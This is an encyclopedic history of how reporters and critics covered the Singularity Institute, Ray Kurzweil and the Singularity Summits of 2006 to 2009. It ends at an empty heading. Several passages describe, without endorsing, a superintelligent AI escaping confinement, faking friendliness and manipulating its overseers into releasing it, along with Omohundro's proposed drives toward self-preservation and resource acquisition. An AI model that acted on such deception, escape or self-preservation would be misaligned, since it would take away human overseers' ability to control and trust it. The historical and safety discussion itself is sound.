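# Press and critical reception of the Singularity Institute and the Singularity movement, 2006 to 2009

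## The Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and the three meanings of "singularity"

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people. Between 2006 and 2009 the public met its ideas mostly at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, or in press reports from it. The institute warned that smarter-than-human AI could be disastrous unless people built it to be friendly to humans. The Summit's best-known speaker, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, forecast a largely happy merger of humans and machines. Both spoke of a "singularity", a predicted break in history that technology would bring about, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, but they meant different things by the word. Reporters and critics often responded to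 the ideas of one while naming the other.

According to the Singularity Institute, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. His title in these years was research fellow. The institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), lists Tyler Emerson as executive director, and he was still running the Summit and answering reporters in September 2008. By July 2009 Michael Vassar had become president and taken over as the press contact.

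The institute wanted Friendly AI, its name for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The worry behind the name goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and added the condition that the first machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* and doubted that anyone could meet the condition by force. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would find a way out, and that rules strict enough to hold it would make it weaker than a rival's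 machine without them. The institute hoped to get the goals right beforehand. Emerson told the press in 2007 that people still had "temporary but powerful leverage" over the outcome.

The institute was small, and a few rich people funded it. The most prominent was Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and president of the hedge fund Clarium Capital. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), he matched up to $100,000 in gifts from other people in February 2006, and the stated uses of the money included the first Summit. A second fundraising challenge, for $400,000 and also backed by Thiel, followed on 10 May 2007, according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, lists three large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and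 $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Even in 2011, the institute listed only four full-time employees when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked about its costs.

### The four Summits

Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Summit, and the institute was only one of several co-sponsors, according to *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, an announcement that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list. The institute organised the second conference itself, and Emerson (2007) named no partner in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. For the third, Fox (2008) circulated a release, *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, that listed fifteen partners. The institute again hosted the fourth, which was the first held outside California, according to the Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009).

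| Date | Place | Host | Co-sponsors or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | Stanford Symbolic Systems Program | Singularity Institute, Clarium Capital, KurzweilAI.net, the design studio MINE, Stanford Transhumanist Association, United Therapeutics |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | Singularity Institute | None named in the news release |
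| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | Singularity Institute | Fifteen, among them Clarium Capital, KurzweilAI.net, the X PRIZE Foundation and IEEE Spectrum |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | Singularity Institute | None named in the news release |

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine named in the third row, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. Four months later it was a partner of the Summit, and its executive editor was on the list of speakers.

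Admission to the Singularity Summit was free in 2006 and cost $50 in 2007. By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, but Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people in the hall, up from the about 600 that Reason (2007) reported in San Francisco. The institute's stated purpose for the conference was public education. In *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky explained the entrance fee by writing that past Summits had been "media successes" but had not succeeded at raising funds.

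The Summit's programme was broad, which affected what a visiting reporter could learn from it. Looking back in *The Singularity Wars*, JoshuaFox (2013) thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute, with speakers discussing whatever advanced technology interested them and the well-known ones lending the institute an air of seriousness without having to share its views. Even the speakers who did address the singularity had different questions, as the 2006 announcement shows. Yudkowsky asked how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, while Kurzweil asked whether the change would be gradual or rapid and how humans would stay in control. Kurzweil therefore acknowledged the danger, but as one part of a much larger and more optimistic forecast.

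### Kurzweil's forecast and his seat on the board

Kurzweil made his name with reading machines for the blind and music synthesisers before he turned to prediction. His 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, is based on accelerating change, the idea that technology improves along smooth exponential curves, so a careful observer can predict when advances will arrive. The science journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever?*, describes Kurzweil making this case in New York in 2009 with a series of graphs of computing power, DNA sequencing and the growth of the internet. Kurzweil told the audience that thirty linear steps take you to 30, while thirty exponential steps take you to a billion, which is about right if each step is a doubling (2^30 is about 1.07 billion).

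Kurzweil used such curves to predict dates. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge in a typed conversation could not tell the machine from a person, and he took that as the mark of human-level AI. He expected the singularity in about 2045, the date that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took from the book in *The Singularity Is Far*, and thought people would be merging with their machines by then. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), published in Fortune, described cell-sized robots that would travel through the bloodstream and enhance the brain, and mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Kurzweil also forecast greatly extended life. In a health book written with the doctor Terry Grossman, he advised readers to stay alive for twenty years, use the life-extending technology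 of that time to gain another twenty, and carry on in this way.

His ties to the institute were close enough to confuse an outsider. He was a keynote speaker at the Summit in 2006 and 2008 and was listed first among the speakers for 2009. (Emerson's list of seventeen speakers for 2007 omits him, but later lists include him.) His website, KurzweilAI, co-sponsored the first Summit and was a partner of the third. Its notice *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) announced the institute's new blog that May. The 2008 release credited him, with Emerson and Thiel, as a founder of the Summit.

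Kurzweil was also a director of the institute, at least on paper, most likely from 2007 to 2010. Fight Aging!'s blog post *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported his appointment to the board alongside the $400,000 challenge, which dates it to about May 2007. His departure date is less certain. Fox gave 2010, relying partly on Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia article still listed him as a director in April 2011. That entry was probably out of date, because a commenter on *SIAI* that year said the board had largely turned over and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent donors.

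Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute by 2013, commented under Fox's essay that he thought Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting. He added that, according to the minutes, Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of his time as a director, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he had not been there at the time. Still, his account makes it hard to treat Kurzweil's forecasts as the institute's policy, as a reader might well do after learning from Zimmer that Kurzweil was "director of" the institute.

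A second organisation with a similar name added to the confusion. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X PRIZE Foundation, founded Singularity University with several others on 20 September 2008. NASA (2009) announced the following February that it would lease the school space at its Ames research centre in California. The school offered a nine-week graduate programme and short courses for executives. One of its ten fields of study covered AI, robotics and cognitive computing; the others ranged from nanotechnology to finance. Singularity University taught people to use fast-moving technology. It was not a branch of the Singularity Institute and did not exist to make AI safe. According to JoshuaFox, Yudkowsky called what it did "technoyay".

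### Three schools of thought

In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Yudkowsky (2007) published a short essay on the institute's blog that tried to separate the different ideas then called "the singularity". He identified three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Change today is faster than it was 500 years ago, when it was already faster than it had been 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technological change also follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

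Vinge stands for the Event Horizon, a name that comes from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. For a hundred thousand years human brains have produced all social and technological progress. Once technology improves on those brains, the core claim runs, the future will differ in kind from the past and will be stranger than most science fiction. On the strong claim it is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer: to know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. (The illustration also shows a limit of the claim, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still expect Deep Blue to win.)

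Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and quickly produces minds far more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

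The core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, technology should improve on human intelligence sooner than people expect. Improved intelligence would then speed up technology again, and a world that smarter minds are remaking would be hard to picture today. These claims don't require an exact date or a perfectly smooth curve.

The strong versions of the three claims contradict each other. Strong Accelerating Change requires a smooth curve that yields dates. Under the strong Event Horizon, nobody can forecast past the arrival of smarter minds, and under the strong Intelligence Explosion, progress should outrun the old curve from then on. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2045, extending the curve from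 there to 2099 gives 27 doublings, a factor of about 134 million. But anyone who makes that forecast claims to know what superhuman engineers will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon. They also assume that those engineers will work at human speed. If the engineers thought a million times faster, to borrow Vinge's figure, and if only thinking took time, a two-year design cycle would last about a minute and the 27 doublings would take under half an hour. Factories and experiments would make the process much slower than that, but there is no reason to expect each doubling to keep taking two years.

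Yudkowsky did not spell out the remaining conflict, between the Event Horizon and his own school. The strong Event Horizon claim is that nobody can predict the future after the first smarter-than-human minds, but his school predicts that a rapid ascent will follow them. The institute's project also depends on rejecting the strong claim, because designing an AI with reliably good goals is pointless if nobody can know anything about how it will behave.

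The chain reaction in the strong Intelligence Explosion depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement sets off. One improvement leads to *k* more in the next round and *k*² in the round after, so the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. For any *k* below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.9, the rounds shrink from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.73, and the chain dies out after ten improvements in all. If *k* is 1.1, the rounds grow, slowly at first. The tenth brings 2.6 improvements, the fiftieth about 117 and the hundredth nearly 13,800, and the total keeps growing until something outside the process limits it.

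A small difference in *k* therefore determines the outcome, and Yudkowsky asserted that it is above 1 without offering a measurement. The outcome also depends on his condition that the improvements be of similar size. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others but each of those is only four-fifths as large, the effective figure is 0.88, and the whole chain adds up to little more than eight times the first step. A sceptic can accept the feedback loop but still reject the explosion, arguing that design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter. The calculation also gives no dates, because it is in rounds of improvement rather than years. Yudkowsky based the speed of the ascent on a separate premise, that progress would move at the pace of transistors instead of human neurons.

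The essay draws sharper distinctions than the usage it was meant to correct. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, in the Event Horizon sense, but Vinge himself quoted an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann, and his 1993 text contains elements of all three schools. Vinge dated the event from the steady progress of hardware, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took the idea of an intelligence runaway from Good, and he described science-fiction writers facing "an opaque wall across the future". The institute also mixed the meanings. Its own definition, quoted in Nicolas Nova's *The Singularity Institute* (2004), compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, where the models of physics break down. Laughing Squid's notice for the 2008 Summit (2008) again used the term "event horizon", a year after Yudkowsky had put himself in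 a different school, and the 2009 release promised a better understanding of "accelerating change".

Yudkowsky complained in the essay that people kept mashing the three schools into "Singularity paste". He disliked a fourth meaning even more, which he called Apocalyptism: the idea that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen, and that it is all "geek religion". He wrote that people got this idea from reading a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity, without learning any of the three theses. The obvious targets of the insult were singularitarians, people who believe that a singularity is coming and want to help it go well, and critics often used that word mockingly. Yudkowsky did not name or quote any newspaper article. His complaint is evidence of how the coverage looked from inside the institute in the autumn of 2007. The institute was itself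 mixing the meanings in its publicity, so reporters were not solely to blame for the confusion.

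## What reporters wrote about the four Summits

Enough reports of the four Summits survive to partly test Yudkowsky's complaint about the press. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, counted more than 40 media outlets at the San Francisco conference. Steve Omohundro, an adviser to the institute and one of the speakers, may have overcounted, since he also put the audience at about 1,000 when the press figure was about 600. Even so, only a small fraction of the articles are still available. Some survive only because a blog or an advocacy group copied them, and people tend to copy what pleases or annoys them. The surviving articles show what a reader could have learned from a particular page, but not how typical that page was or what its readers came to believe.

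### 2006 and 2007: Yudkowsky, Thiel and the wire story

The San Francisco Chronicle previewed the first Summit in May 2006. A science blogger's post, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), lists the preview alongside other coverage, including a series of blog posts by Kurzweil's publicist. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, reposted the preview's opening, in which the reporter described the singularity as the point at which an intelligence born of technology can rapidly improve its own programming and becomes too powerful for people to predict. This definition combines two of Yudkowsky's three schools, the Intelligence Explosion and the Event Horizon. The article mentions Yudkowsky before Kurzweil. Yudkowsky told the Chronicle that the result could be "very, very good if we get it right" and "very, very bad" otherwise. His remark summarized the institute's position but did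 not explain what getting it right would take.

A year later Peter Thiel was the main figure. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, previewed the second Summit for the Chronicle and relied on Thiel and Emerson, who had to explain why anyone should listen after decades of broken promises about AI. Thiel said the pendulum had swung too far and people now underestimated AI. Emerson conceded that early researchers had badly misjudged the complexity of human intelligence, but pointed to narrower systems that worked, such as Google's search engine and Stanley, the Volkswagen that drove itself across the Mojave Desert in 2005. Abate wrote about machines that might improve themselves without their makers' approval and called the institute an "AI ethics outfit", but he did not mention Friendly AI. He also reported that the institute found its patron when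 Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, invited Thiel to dinner with Yudkowsky and the two men got on well. Kurzweil appears in the article only as the previous year's headliner and the author of the movement's "unofficial bible".

The Associated Press distributed a story from the conference, and the fullest surviving version is Fox News' *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*. The reporter named the institute as organiser, mentioned Yudkowsky's research on "friendly artificial intelligence" and reported that his greatest fear was that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turns hostile. "Hostile" suggests malice, but the institute's argument did not depend on malice. At the 2009 Summit, according to Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, the institute's Anna Salamon explained that a smarter intelligence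 might get rid of people simply because their matter was not arranged in the best way for its goals.

The AP story also gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity, when it was his date for human-level AI. The story ended with Yudkowsky, who declined to name a date but said that being unable to predict the day was "no excuse for closing your eyes". The two men's positions appeared a few paragraphs apart, but the reporter called Kurzweil the institute's director and did not tell readers that the two men disagreed. Unnamed critics in the story mocked "techno-salvation" and a coming "nerdocalypse".

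Other outlets then cut the story or joked about it. China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007) ends after the opening paragraphs, before any mention of the institute or Yudkowsky. In *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!*, on the hardware site HotHardware, Sullivan copied the sentence about Yudkowsky's fear and replied that Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, was now active. He added that Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, could at least go home and make a peanut butter sandwich. This is very close to what Yudkowsky complained of, a blog post about a news story. Sullivan's readers did see the institute's fear, but they saw no argument for it because the AP reporter had not supplied one.

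### Bailey's argument and Norvig's figures

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, did include the argument. Bailey (2007) wrote near the top of *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that the institute's chief goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. He then described the three schools as Yudkowsky had presented them on stage, though even he mixed them slightly when he wrote that "exponentially accelerating information technology" would produce such an AI, a premise of Kurzweil's that the institute did not need.

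Bailey drew his reason for worry mostly from Omohundro's talk. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would act as an ultra-rational economic agent with four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The drive to acquire resources could put it in dangerous competition with people, even if nobody had built it to harm them. Omohundro proposed teaching such machines humanity's highest values. Yudkowsky illustrated a difficulty with this by asking the audience to imagine the values the ancient Greeks would have given their AIs. Bailey commented that such machines would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

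Bailey also considered whether anyone should build such a machine. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed giving up the research, and the transhumanist James Hughes had suggested that only governments should own dangerous AIs, as they do nuclear weapons. Bailey answered that governments can be murderous and that nobody could permanently stop people from building AIs in secret. He therefore concluded that everyone should "hope for and support" the institute's efforts to create friendly AI first. That conclusion depends on the institute having some real chance of success, and he gave no evidence that it did.

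The sceptic in Bailey's report was Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who doubted that progress in general was accelerating. He said that world GDP had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed the same pattern. Growth at a steady percentage is still exponential, but at 1.6% output takes about 44 years to double, compared with about two for the number of transistors on a chip. One of Norvig's examples supported the opposing view. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined an archive of a few billion pages that only one person could search at a time. Twenty years later Google held tens of billions of pages and served tens of thousands of users at once.

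Kurzweil, who took part by video link, replied that his claims of acceleration were generally about information technology. He added that GDP figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new and far more capable iMac cost $1,149. This is a fair answer for computers but not for life expectancy, because life expectancy figures don't miss gains in the way GDP figures do, and Kurzweil was forecasting greatly extended lives. The dispute has little bearing on the institute's case, since an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can improve itself, whether or not the economy was already accelerating.

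### 2008: "nonsense" and an accidental tourist

In a 2008 Guardian article on the singularity, Wendy Grossman quoted John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", who dismissed the idea as "nonsense". McCarthy was the most eminent AI researcher to attack it in any of these reports. Grossman named neither the institute nor Yudkowsky, so her readers could not tell whether McCarthy was rejecting the institute's warning, Kurzweil's forecast or both.

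Sonia Arrison (2008), in *Technological Singularity: Utopia or Annihilation?*, a column for TechNewsWorld, named the institute as the host in San Jose, where an estimated 500 people attended. She credited Kurzweil with popularising the idea and opened with the phrase "rapture of the nerds". One speaker, the economist James Miller, joked that a rational believer would have stayed at home, since dying on the way to the conference would mean missing utopia. When asked how this differed from a Christian belief in the end of time, he said the two were essentially the same. His point was that both promise a reward so large that a believer should avoid anything that might forfeit it.

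Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, kept his distance, saying he felt "like an accidental tourist" and talking about his company's research, including silicon biosensors and programmable matter. The following year, the chemist Nadrian Seeman, who builds devices from DNA, told a reporter that he had hardly heard of the singularity and wasn't sure why the organisers had invited him. The NZ Herald was therefore mistaken to treat the guest list as a list of believers. In an article on Kurzweil, it said that an "equally illustrious bunch" shared his ideas, then praised the businessmen and academics at the 2008 Summit.

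### 2009: Kurzweil at the centre

In New York, Kurzweil appeared on stage on both days, and most reporters organised their accounts around him. In *Machine Intelligence*, an article for Forbes, Myers (2009) called him the singularity's "main man". She named the institute as organiser and quoted Vassar as saying that humans in a post-singularity world would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today. She did not explain why humans would be powerless, or mention that the institute existed to prevent the bad version of that outcome. The sceptic in her article was Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin said that human-comparable AI was nowhere close and that none of his colleagues ever mentioned the singularity. One student's impression is weak evidence about a profession, but it suggests that the idea had made little headway in ordinary computer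 science.

In Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009), the student journalist Olivia Koski attributed the whole event to Kurzweil's vision. She presented friendliness as a hope that superintelligent beings will form a mutually beneficial bond with humans instead of enslaving them. She mentioned the institute only at the end, when a "friend" of the organisation asked the audience for money. Her article gives no sign that the organisers regarded friendliness as an unsolved engineering problem.

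Ari Schulman, who posted live reports for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of such technological hopes, was the harshest observer there. The master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone had come. Kurzweil then commented on the day's other speakers instead of giving a formal talk, and ran twenty minutes over. (Koski reports that he showed more than a hundred slides that day, but Schulman was writing as it happened, so Koski probably confused it with Kurzweil's talk on the second day.) The second day's talk was a reply to critics, and Schulman complained that Kurzweil had answered common misconceptions and avoided his best opponents. He wrote that the audience had come "for the man, not for the ideas".

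Schulman also reported Kurzweil's answer to the problem that occupied the institute, which was how to ensure that future AIs follow the right values. Kurzweil thought the best way was for people to hold those values now. This leaves out the hard part, since people with excellent values could still build a machine that does not share them.

Schulman paid much less attention to the institute's own case. He did not write up Salamon's opening talk in detail because he was having trouble setting up, and he dismissed it in The New Atlantis as a fairly standard speech on "promise and peril". In *Singularity Summit 2009*, published by Discover, Khan (2009) wrote that Salamon had to hurry at the end. Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks, and did not make the case for Friendly AI either. Schulman objected to one of his examples, the conjunction fallacy, which people commit when they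 find a detailed story more likely than a simpler one, although each added detail can only lower the probability. Schulman replied that "plausible" does not mean "probable".

Schulman's closing retrospective, which the blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) quotes at length, is more sympathetic to the audience. Many attendees had known the movement only through the internet and wanted to talk with the speakers, but the organisers gave them lectures. He thought this was the wrong format because the singularity "is a movement", not a science or an academic discipline. The blogger, a supporter, called the retrospective upbeat and proposed that future Summits borrow from political rallies and revival meetings, even though critics used the comparison with religion as an insult.

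Bailey, again writing for Reason, explained the institute's purpose again. He also reported that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested running a self-improving AI inside a sealed computing environment and releasing it only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that nobody could check the AI without looking in, and that a much smarter mind would notice the observers and manipulate them into letting it out. It could also pretend to be friendly. His objection is close to Vinge's 1993 argument against confinement. It also supports the institute's case, which complicates the contrast between Kurzweil and the institute.

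Thiel asked the same audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. Bailey estimated by eye that about 5% raised their hands for a singularity in which robots kill everyone, and about 30% each for a singularity that takes too long to arrive and for bioterrorism. His figures are rough, and all seven add up to 110%, but the sixfold difference suggests that many people who paid to attend the institute's conference did not share its main fear. Thiel said that he too worried most about delay. He argued that rich countries rely on growth to meet their future needs, and that without fast technological progress Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and retire at 80. Myers, Khan and John Derbyshire of National Review all reported versions of his argument, which made it one of the most widely covered talks of the weekend.

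Carl Zimmer wrote his account for Playboy, and Scientific American later published a version adapted for his e-book. Zimmer introduced the institute through Kurzweil and directed most of his scepticism at Kurzweil's forecasts. He mainly objected that scientific understanding does not keep pace with computing power. As an example, he noted that scientists had decoded the genomes of 4,087 flu viruses by October 2009, but New Yorkers facing swine flu could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. He also quoted John Horgan's essay "Science Cult" and asked the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns about uploading a person's mind. "This is not going to happen," Sporns said, though he did expect robots with humanlike cognition.

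Zimmer ended with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who he had hoped would demolish the idea of the singularity. Marcus rejected a speaker's claim that humanlike AI was ten years away, but he feared that people might one day build a machine able to expand its own intelligence without their help, and he wanted planning to start immediately. This was almost exactly the institute's concern, but Zimmer presented it as the view of a sober outsider and did not connect it with the institute, which had invited them both.

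| Report | Who stands for the subject | Institute named? | Its warning explained? | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle, 2006, opening as reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society | Yudkowsky, then Kurzweil | Yes, as co-sponsor | In one sentence | None |
| Abate, Chronicle, 2007 | Thiel and Emerson | Yes | In part, without Friendly AI | None |
| Associated Press, 2007, on Fox News | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil | Yes | Briefly, as fear of a hostile AI | Unnamed critics |
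| Bailey, Reason, 2007 | Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and other speakers | Yes | Yes | Peter Norvig |
| Arrison, TechNewsWorld, 2008 | Kurzweil | Yes, as host | No | None; Rattner keeps his distance |
| Myers, Forbes, 2009 | Kurzweil | Yes, as organiser | No | Ariel Rabkin |
| Schulman, The New Atlantis, 2009 | Kurzweil | Yes, as organiser | Barely | Schulman himself |
| Bailey, Reason, 2009 | Salamon, Chalmers, Kurzweil and Thiel | Yes | Yes | None |
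| Zimmer, Playboy, 2009 | Kurzweil | Yes, through Kurzweil | No | Olaf Sporns, John Horgan |

Every reporter in the table named the institute, but only Bailey explained its warning properly. Of the named scientists who objected, Norvig doubted general acceleration, Rabkin thought human-level AI was far off, and Sporns rejected mind uploading. None of them addressed the institute's warning that a machine smarter than people would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. The institute's own people and Thiel were most prominent in 2007, perhaps because Kurzweil appeared only on a screen that year, though with so few articles that could be chance.

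### The Kurzweil profiles and Geraci's argument

Magazines and newspapers also wrote about Kurzweil outside the Summits. Rolling Stone profiled him in February 2009, two years after Fortune, and the New York Times had discussed him favourably in 2008. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, used both articles in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) in an argument about how ideas like Kurzweil's spread. Apocalyptic AI is his name for the belief, found in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, that machines will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will upload their minds and live forever. He saw in it the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: an intolerable present, an inevitable and imminent break, and new bodies in a purified world.

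Geraci argued that coverage helped this belief even when the writer rejected it. David Kushner, who wrote the Rolling Stone profile, did not share Kurzweil's view and quoted several opponents. Geraci thought the profile, which the Chicago Tribune soon quoted, still gave Kurzweil another place to present his case and win followers. He thought novelists also help the belief when they write dark stories about uploaded minds, because the stories make the idea familiar.

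Geraci's account of how people come to hear of an idea is plausible, but it is weaker on how they come to believe it. He counted both favourable and hostile articles as signs of growing influence, so almost no coverage could have counted against him. His more direct evidence is a survey, promoted on the website robots.net, in which 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of Apocalyptic AI. Respondents to such a survey are likely to be keener than most, and reading a book is not the same as agreeing with it. When he visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

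Derbyshire was the only reporter who measured a change of mind, and he measured his own. He rated his belief in the singularity from 0 (utter incredulity) to 10 (unquestioning faith), and it rose from 4 before the 2009 Summit to 6 after it. He called Kurzweil the Summit's star performer and did not mention the institute. If press coverage did win converts, as Geraci supposed, by 2009 they would mostly have read about Kurzweil's promise of a longer life, since reporters left out the institute's warning or cut it to a line.

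## IEEE Spectrum's special report of June 2008

IEEE Spectrum gave the singularity a special report, whereas reporters at the Summits had a day or two and a short article to explain it. The magazine asked specialists to judge the parts that fell within their own fields. The executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, wrote in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, that the editors had invited about half a dozen people whose achievements and writings had impressed them. With a few exceptions, they picked people who had neither embraced nor rejected the singularity in public. Vinge, who wrote the closing essay, was an obvious exception. Kurzweil contributed no article, though the journalist Tekla Perry quoted him in a short piece about a student who had worked with him.

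The editors also influenced the tone. Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher, wrote on his blog in *Coming soon (or not)* (2008) that his brief was to assess what nanotechnology could contribute to a singularity on Kurzweil's timescale. The contents page advertised his article with the claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Jones had not written that, as the Foresight Institute pointed out in *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, and he had rejected the claim in an earlier book. According to the economist Robin Hanson, his last draft had suggested that the economy "may" go through an upheaval as dramatic as the industrial revolution. In the printed version, he expects a more dramatic one.

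Zorpette complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He thought editors could run them without losing self-respect because the people promoting uploading and nanorobots had impressive achievements, usually in fields other than neuroscience or biology. His case against Kurzweil was mostly about motive. He argued that believers predicted fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". That is a good reason to distrust their dates, but it does not show that the machines are impossible. Zorpette thought that the brain is a computer and that engineers would eventually re-create consciousness. He acknowledged that some versions of the singularity leave out everlasting life, but he gave them little space. He attributed the idea of machines preying on people to science-fiction writers and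 did not name the institute.

### Consciousness and uploading

In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan (2008) examined a calculation that believers in uploading often use. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each handles ten electrical pulses a second, the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade if trends continued. But a fast computer cannot copy a mind unless someone knows the neural code, the way the brain represents information in those pulses, and neuroscientists do not know it. An abridged edition of the special report, Ross's *The Singularity* (2008), includes Horgan's list of candidate codes. The information might lie in how often a neuron fires, in the exact timing of its pulses, in competition between large groups of neurons or in many neurons firing in step.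 Wolf Singer, the leading advocate of synchronised firing, thought the brain probably uses several codes at once.

Horgan also pointed out that researchers could reach individual neurons only with electrodes pushed through holes in the skull, so believers were counting on nanorobots that did not exist. He added that the neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected the brain computes through genes and hormones too, in which case the figure of 10 quadrillion is far too low. These are strong objections to uploading by 2030 or 2045, but much weaker objections to machine intelligence in general, because engineers can build a machine that designs better machines without copying anyone's brain.

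The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, thought that people would eventually build a conscious machine. They began with what consciousness does not require. Dreamers are conscious while almost cut off from the world, and infants are conscious without language. The patient H.M. stayed conscious after surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new long-term memories. Koch and Tononi proposed that consciousness depends on integrated information, the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. They measured it in bits and called it Φ.

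Their example was a camera chip with a million light sensors, each of which is either on or off. The chip can record 2^1,000,000 patterns, which amounts to a million bits. But each sensor works alone and supplies one bit, so the separate sensors account for all million bits and the chip's Φ is zero. The brain's parts constantly affect one another, and nobody can divide up the experience of seeing a picture in this way.

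Koch and Tononi doubted that anyone would build a conscious machine by copying a brain. Scientists had published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but more than twenty years later no one had a working model of how that nervous system functions. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. They thought it more plausible to start with a simplified, mammal-like design and let it evolve.

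Koch and Tononi also proposed testing a machine by showing it a picture, such as a film still of a liquor-store robbery, and asking what is happening. A machine as conscious as a person should be able to describe any scene as well as a person can. The test is a better measure of ability than of experience. Infants and dogs, which they counted as conscious, could not describe the robbery, and a machine might describe it well with very little integration between its parts.

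Both articles bear on Kurzweil's promise that people will survive as software. An intelligence explosion does not require consciousness or uploading. A program that designs better programs could start one whether or not it felt anything, and it would be just as dangerous if its goals were wrong.

### Nanotechnology and exponential curves

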